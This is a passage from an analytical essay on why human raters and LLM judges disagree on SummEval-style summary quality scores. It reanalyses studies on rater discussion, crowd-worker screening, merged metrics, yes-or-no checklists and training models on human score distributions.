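Chiang and Lee's fluency prompt gives the best estimate of the remaining gap between models and human raters on SummEval, because it uses the raters' wording. ChatGPT's correlation with the human ratings was 0.479, and GPT-4's was 0.617 in Hu and colleagues' test. Both studies averaged 20 answers per summary, which removes most of the random variation in the models' scores.

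The size of these correlations suggests that the human ratings are the experts' averages. If so, noise in the ratings would limit a perfect judge to a correlation of about 0.94. Correcting for this noise gives correlations of 0.51 for ChatGPT and 0.65 for GPT-4. Using the experts' first-round alpha of 0.413 as the reliability instead raises them to 0.58 and 0.75.

The difference between G-Eval's mismatched prompt and the matched one was only about 0.02 for GPT-4. For ChatGPT, it was statistically significant, but its size is unknown. The definition's wording therefore seems to explain a small part of the gap on fluency, at least for GPT-4. The rest could come from differences in scale use, missed faults or a different idea of fluency. The experts gave so many summaries a 5 that scale use alone could explain a noticeable share of the gap.

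The prompt probably affects the scores more than the ranking, because mentioning capital letters in the definition could lower nearly every lowercase summary's score by a point.

Newer models haven't closed the gap either. Han and Kim's five models still often disagreed with the experts, even when given SummEval's original guidelines. Subasic and colleagues compared GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 on the same tasks and prompts, and Cohen's kappa between the two models was 0.82 for objective tasks but 0.25 for summarization. This shows that the same instructions can produce different scores, even from two models made by the same company. Subasic and colleagues take it as evidence that newer models are just as sensitive to wording, but it measures disagreement between models rather than sensitivity to wording.

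None of these studies gives current models a deliberately changed definition on SummEval. Subasic and colleagues explicitly limited theirs to rewording. A simple test would be to have a model score the same lowercase summaries under two definitions of fluency, one that includes capitalization and one that excludes it. If the scores stayed the same, the model would be ignoring the definition. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would do this, but many current models reason at length before they answer. If Chiang and Lee are right that analyzing first makes a model stick to its criteria, the written definition may matter more for current models than it did for those two.

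## Whether shared definitions and training bring raters together

If raters disagree because they define a metric differently, they should agree more once they share a definition, even on summaries they haven't discussed. Researchers have had raters talk through their disagreements, tested crowd workers before hiring them, cut the number of metrics, split metrics into yes-or-no questions and trained models on human scores. Most of these remedies raised agreement on at least one measure. But agreement also rises when raters become equally strict, make fewer careless mistakes or rate summaries that differ more in quality.

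### Discussing disagreements

SummEval's experts reached their alpha of 0.713 after seeing one another's scores. Two later studies of opinion summaries, which condense product reviews, had raters go further and settle their differences. Siledar, Nath and colleagues (2024), in *One Prompt To Rule Them All*, had three master's students score 416 summaries on seven qualities. If any two scores were two or more points apart, the students discussed the case until all three scores were within one point. Attri, Attri and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization*, applied the same rule to 700 summaries that also drew on product descriptions. These are the alphas before and after discussion:

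| Quality | Siledar, before | Siledar, after | Attri, before | Attri, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Coherence | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Relevance | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Faithfulness | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Aspect coverage | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Sentiment consistency | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Specificity | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
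| Average | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

The rule itself guarantees much of the increase. If three whole-number scores are within one point of each other, the average squared difference between them is at most (0 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. If the scores as a whole have a standard deviation of 1, the expected disagreement is 2, so alpha with interval distance can't be lower than 1 − 0.67 / 2 = 0.67, even if the raters settle every dispute at random.

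In both studies, specificity had the lowest alpha at first, and its alpha rose the most. A rule that removes large gaps between raters' scores would have this effect, because it changes the most scores where raters disagree the most. Attri and colleagues credit comprehensive guidelines for the improvement on relevance, but alpha for relevance rose by 0.16, the average rise for all seven qualities.

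First-round agreement may be better evidence of whether guidelines help, since the raters had not yet discussed their scores. It was 0.70 among Attri and colleagues' raters and 0.50 among Siledar and colleagues'. Clearer instructions could have contributed to this difference, but the raters and the summaries also differed.

Neither study tested whether discussion produces a shared definition. To test this, raters who had discussed the original summaries would score new ones alone, as would a second group that had scored the originals without discussing them. If the first group had only conformed on the disputed cases, its members would agree no better on the new summaries than the second group's. If the first group's alpha rose but its correlations didn't, the discussion would mainly have made the raters equally strict. A rise in both would suggest a shared definition.

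### Testing crowd workers first

Careful selection of crowd workers can bring their scores much closer to experts' scores than they were in SummEval. Iskender, Polzehl and Möller (2020), in *Best Practices for Crowd-based Evaluation of German Summarization*, used 50 summaries consisting of sentences copied from a Deutsche Telekom customer forum. Workers had to pass a German test and then recognize deliberately good and bad summaries. The researchers also discarded any answer that took less than 90 seconds. Forty-six people took part, and 24 of them scored each summary for nine qualities on a five-point scale.

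The two experts, both master's students in linguistics, often disagreed at first. After they met to discuss their disagreements, their alphas were between 0.63 and 0.91. They also wrote a more detailed catalogue of criteria for future experiments. Giving it to new raters would be a good test of whether a definition can be passed on.

Iskender and colleagues combined the crowd scores in four ways:

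- The mean of all scores.
- The majority vote, meaning the most common score.
- CrowdTruth, which takes disagreement among workers into account.
- MACE, which estimates how competent each worker is and which answer is most likely.

These are the Spearman correlations with the experts' average:

| Quality | Mean | Majority vote | CrowdTruth | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.730 | 0.624 | 0.702 | 0.654 |
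| Grammaticality | 0.706 | 0.696 | 0.721 | 0.633 |
| Non-redundancy | 0.581 | 0.523 | 0.553 | 0.490 |
| Referential clarity | 0.741 | 0.619 | 0.726 | 0.647 |
| Focus | 0.656 | 0.516 | 0.636 | 0.516 |
| Structure and coherence | 0.828 | 0.690 | 0.834 | 0.748 |
| Usefulness of the summary | 0.688 | 0.600 | 0.677 | 0.561 |
| Usefulness of the forum posts | 0.464 | Not significant | 0.435 | Not significant |
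| Informativeness of the summary | 0.619 | 0.482 | 0.609 | 0.523 |

The simple mean did about as well as CrowdTruth and better than the other two. Majority voting loses information, because a summary with thirteen 4s and eleven 5s gets the same score as one with thirteen 4s and eleven 2s.

With only 50 summaries, these correlations are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the lowest correlation in the first column runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.65. Even the lower end of that interval is well above SummEval's correlations of 0.01 to 0.07.

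Using 24 workers per summary instead of five explains little of the contrast. Iskender and colleagues found that the correlations rose little after five to eight workers. If a single worker's reliability were only 0.3, cutting the number of workers from 24 to five would lower a correlation of 0.83 to about 0.72, by the Spearman-Brown formula.

The tests and the time limit probably mattered more. SummEval's workers didn't have to pass any test. The German task was also simpler, because workers saw one summary at a time and rated its language before seeing the forum posts. Copied sentences contain few factual errors, and the study had no separate metric for consistency. For most qualities, crowd workers and experts agreed better when the summaries and posts were short and easy to read, which suggests that some disagreement comes from the effort required and from careless mistakes. Without a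 group of untested workers for comparison, we can't tell how much each of these differences contributed. SummEval's released crowd scores may also be matched to the wrong summaries, in which case part of the contrast between the studies isn't real.

The German workers were slightly stricter than the experts on five qualities. The largest gap was on grammaticality, where the workers' median was 3.67 and the experts' was 4.0. The two groups still ranked the summaries similarly.

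The high correlations don't prove that the workers shared the experts' definition of each quality. If experts' scores for different qualities rise and fall together, a worker with only a general impression of each summary could match the experts fairly well on all nine. The second test selected people who already agreed with the researchers about which summaries were good or bad, so it shows that such people exist but not that instructions can teach others to judge the same way.

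### Using fewer metrics

Raters who can't tell metrics apart might agree more if they had fewer to score. Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond N-Grams*, collected scores for summaries in eight languages. When they tried SummEval's four metrics, agreement was close to zero, and they concluded that raters struggled to tell the metrics apart. They kept two metrics, coherence, which now included grammar, and how well a summary captures the main ideas, which they mostly call completeness. On a scale of 1 to 4, agreement (alpha) then averaged 0.40 for coherence and 0.47 for completeness.

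But confusion between metrics shouldn't reduce agreement to zero. SummEval's crowd workers barely distinguished between the metrics, yet their alpha was about 0.5 on each.

The summaries may explain the raters' agreement better than shared definitions and training do. Scores in an earlier round had been too close together, so Mondshine and colleagues damaged a third of the summaries. They scrambled sentences or reduced words to their dictionary forms to harm coherence, and swapped names or inserted an unrelated sentence to harm completeness. This spreads the scores out, which raises alpha even if raters disagree as much as before.

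The coherence scores for Yoruba show how large this effect can be. They have a standard deviation of 0.9 and an alpha of 0.40, so the expected disagreement is 2 × 0.9² = 1.62 and the observed disagreement is 0.60 × 1.62 = 0.97. If the standard deviation were 0.7 and the observed disagreement stayed the same, alpha would be about zero. A modest increase in the spread of scores could therefore account for the whole improvement.

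Merging metrics removes some disputes about definitions, such as whether an ungrammatical sentence is a fault of fluency or coherence. A summary that swaps names would lose points for consistency in SummEval, but under the merged metrics it loses points for completeness. However, the two metrics that remain resemble coherence and relevance, the pair that SummEval's experts found hardest to separate. A developer also can't tell from a merged score whether a system writes bad sentences or puts good ones in the wrong order.

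### Splitting metrics into yes-or-no questions

Another approach replaces each metric with many smaller questions. For *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) chose the aspects of each metric by hand and wrote a few questions, such as whether all words are spelled correctly. GPT-4o then added more specific questions and filtered out unsuitable ones. The final checklists have 23 questions for coherence, 29 for consistency, 35 for fluency and 26 for relevance. A summary's score is the share of questions that a model answers yes.

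Lee and colleagues tested 12 models on SummEval and compared the checklists with G-Eval's prompts, which ask for one score per metric. The average Spearman correlation with human scores was 0.40 with G-Eval's prompts and 0.48 with the checklists. Weaker judges gained the most. Mistral Small rose from 0.18 to 0.45, while GPT-4 Turbo rose only from 0.51 to 0.52.

Agreement between the models seemed to improve much more, with alpha rising from 0.09 to 0.48. To check whether the yes-or-no format alone was responsible, Lee and colleagues converted G-Eval's scores into yes or no. This raised Fleiss' kappa from 0.19 to 0.28, compared with 0.48 for the checklists, but raised alpha only to 0.11. For this many yes-or-no answers, alpha and kappa should be almost identical, as they are for the checklists, so the alphas for G-Eval look wrong. Going by kappa, the format accounts for about a third of the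 improvement.

The checklist figures also seem to measure agreement on individual questions, not on final scores. If all models answered yes to one question and no to another for every summary, their kappa would be 1, but every summary would get the same score.

Averaging Lee and colleagues' correlations over the 12 models gives these results for each metric:

| Metric | Correlation with humans, G-Eval | Correlation with humans, checklist | Kappa between models, G-Eval | Kappa between models, checklist |
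|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Consistency | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Fluency | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Relevance | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

With a shared checklist, the models agreed with each other far more on relevance, but their scores came no closer to the human scores. The checklist gives the models a common definition, which may differ from the one the human raters used.

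Lee and colleagues also had three people with a research background answer the relevance questions for 100 summaries. The three people had a kappa of 0.53 with each other, and adding three large models lowered it only to 0.49, which the paper calls high agreement. But the three models had a kappa of 0.88 with each other on the full dataset. If they agreed as well on these 100 summaries, the average kappa between a person and a model was roughly 0.35. Six raters form 15 pairs, whose kappas add up to 15 × 0.49 = 7.35. The three human pairs and three model pairs account for 3 × 0.53 + 3 × 0.88 = 4.23, which leaves 3.12 for the nine mixed pairs. Even with the same narrow questions, people and models often gave different answers.

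The fluency results also suggest that the human raters departed from the written definition. On summaries they rated below 3, the checklist matched their fluency scores less well than G-Eval did. Lee and colleagues think the raters cared more about readability than about strict grammar.

The human raters may have given some questions more weight than others. Lee and colleagues tested this by learning a weight for each question from a fifth of the human scores, but the correlation improved for only two of the 12 models. This is weak evidence against the idea, since a fifth of SummEval is only 320 summaries. Nguyen and Ghose got a smaller error by learning how to combine the answers, but this doesn't establish that the raters weighted the questions differently, because error also shrinks when a model learns how strict the raters are.

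Nguyen and Ghose expect many small questions to limit the effect of a misreading, because a judge that misreads one question is unlikely to misread every related one. This should reduce noise, but it won't help if a judge makes the same mistake throughout, for instance by treating false facts as bad writing and answering no to several fluency questions.

*Ask, Don't Judge* (2026) introduces a similar method, BinEval, in which a language model writes the questions from the task's instructions. According to NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, a summary of the paper, BinEval with Claude correlated with SummEval's human scores at an average Spearman of 0.563 and Kendall's tau of 0.491. It correlated better with the human scores than G-Eval with GPT-4 did on every metric except relevance, and its scores were distributed more like the human scores than other judges'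 were. But splitting the metrics into questions isn't the only way to reach this level, since Han and Kim's five newer models reached a similar tau with ordinary scores on part of SummEval.

In a BinEval experiment, an open model, gpt-oss-120b, also revised its evaluation prompt based on where its judgments differed from human ratings. Its correlation with those ratings rose by 0.119 on fluency and improved on two other metrics, but not on relevance. If such gains carry over to summaries that weren't used for the revision, part of the gap between the model and the human raters came from instructions that didn't convey what the raters wanted. In another version, the model learned from Claude Sonnet 4's judgments, and its correlation on consistency rose by 0.136.

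### Training a model on the human score distribution

Since experts, crowd workers and models have such different score distributions, a natural idea is to train a model to reproduce the human one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, did this separately for each summary and metric. The target is the share of human raters who gave each score. The model's distribution consists of the probabilities it assigns to the answers 1 to 5. Training reduces the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

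KL = Σ pᵢ · log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here, pᵢ is the share of human raters who gave the score i, and qᵢ is the model's probability for it. KL is 0 if the distributions are identical and grows quickly when the model gives little probability to a score that many people chose. Take an invented summary with eight human ratings and two models:

| Score | Human raters | Overconfident model | Well-matched model |
|---|---|---|---|
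| 1 | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| 2 | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| 3 | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| 4 | 25% | 5% | 25% |
| 5 | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| KL | | 0.64 | 0.06 |

The second model reflects the distribution of human ratings much better, but both models would give 5 as their single answer. If they instead drew answers at random from their probabilities, the first, overconfident model would match a randomly chosen rater 47% of the time and the second only 36%. A model can therefore reflect the distribution better and still agree with individual raters less often.

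Chen and colleagues added to this basic method by rewarding the model for predicting the most common human score, which made training more stable. They also trained it on slightly altered targets, chosen to be as difficult for it as possible, because a few ratings give only a rough estimate of what people think.

They used 80% of the cases for training and the rest for testing. In the table below, accuracy is how often the model's most likely score was also the most common human score:

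| Model | Training | KL | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 4.94 | 22.7% |
| | Most common human score | 0.74 | 45.8% |
| | Human distribution | 0.52 | 46.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 3.60 | 29.5% |
| | Most common human score | 0.59 | 45.9% |
| | Human distribution | 0.51 | 47.8% |

Training on human scores improved accuracy a lot, but training on the whole distribution added very little. For Qwen, the two kinds of training differ by 0.8 percentage points, or about eight of the roughly 1,021 test cases. The distributions moved closer together, but agreement on individual summaries hardly changed.

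Even the large jump in accuracy from ordinary training doesn't show that the models learned the human raters' definitions. A model could improve a lot just by learning which scores are common for each metric. Chen and colleagues could have checked this with a baseline that ignores the summary and always predicts the metric's usual distribution of scores. Correlations would show whether training improved the ranking of the summaries. They also treated each metric as a separate case, so unless they kept all four scores for a summary in the same split, a model could be trained on a summary's fluency score and tested on its coherence score.

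SummEval's human raters include both experts and crowd workers, whose scores are almost unrelated. If the target pools these scores, as seems likely, a model that reproduced it perfectly would predict how often people disagree without applying either group's definition.

### What each remedy changes

The evidence suggests these effects on strictness, noise and definitions:

| Remedy | Strictness and scale use | Noise | Definition |
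|---|---|---|---|
| Discussing disagreements | Brings scores together in the discussed cases | Corrects some mistakes | Unknown without a test on new summaries |
| Testing crowd workers | Small differences remain | Probably removes careless answers | Selects people who may already share it |
| Using fewer metrics | No clear effect | No clear effect | Removes some boundaries between metrics |
| Asking yes-or-no questions | Replaces the five-point scale | Averages out isolated mistakes | Gives models a common one, which may differ from the experts' |
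| Training on human distributions | Probably teaches the model which scores are common | Reproduces human disagreement | Not shown |
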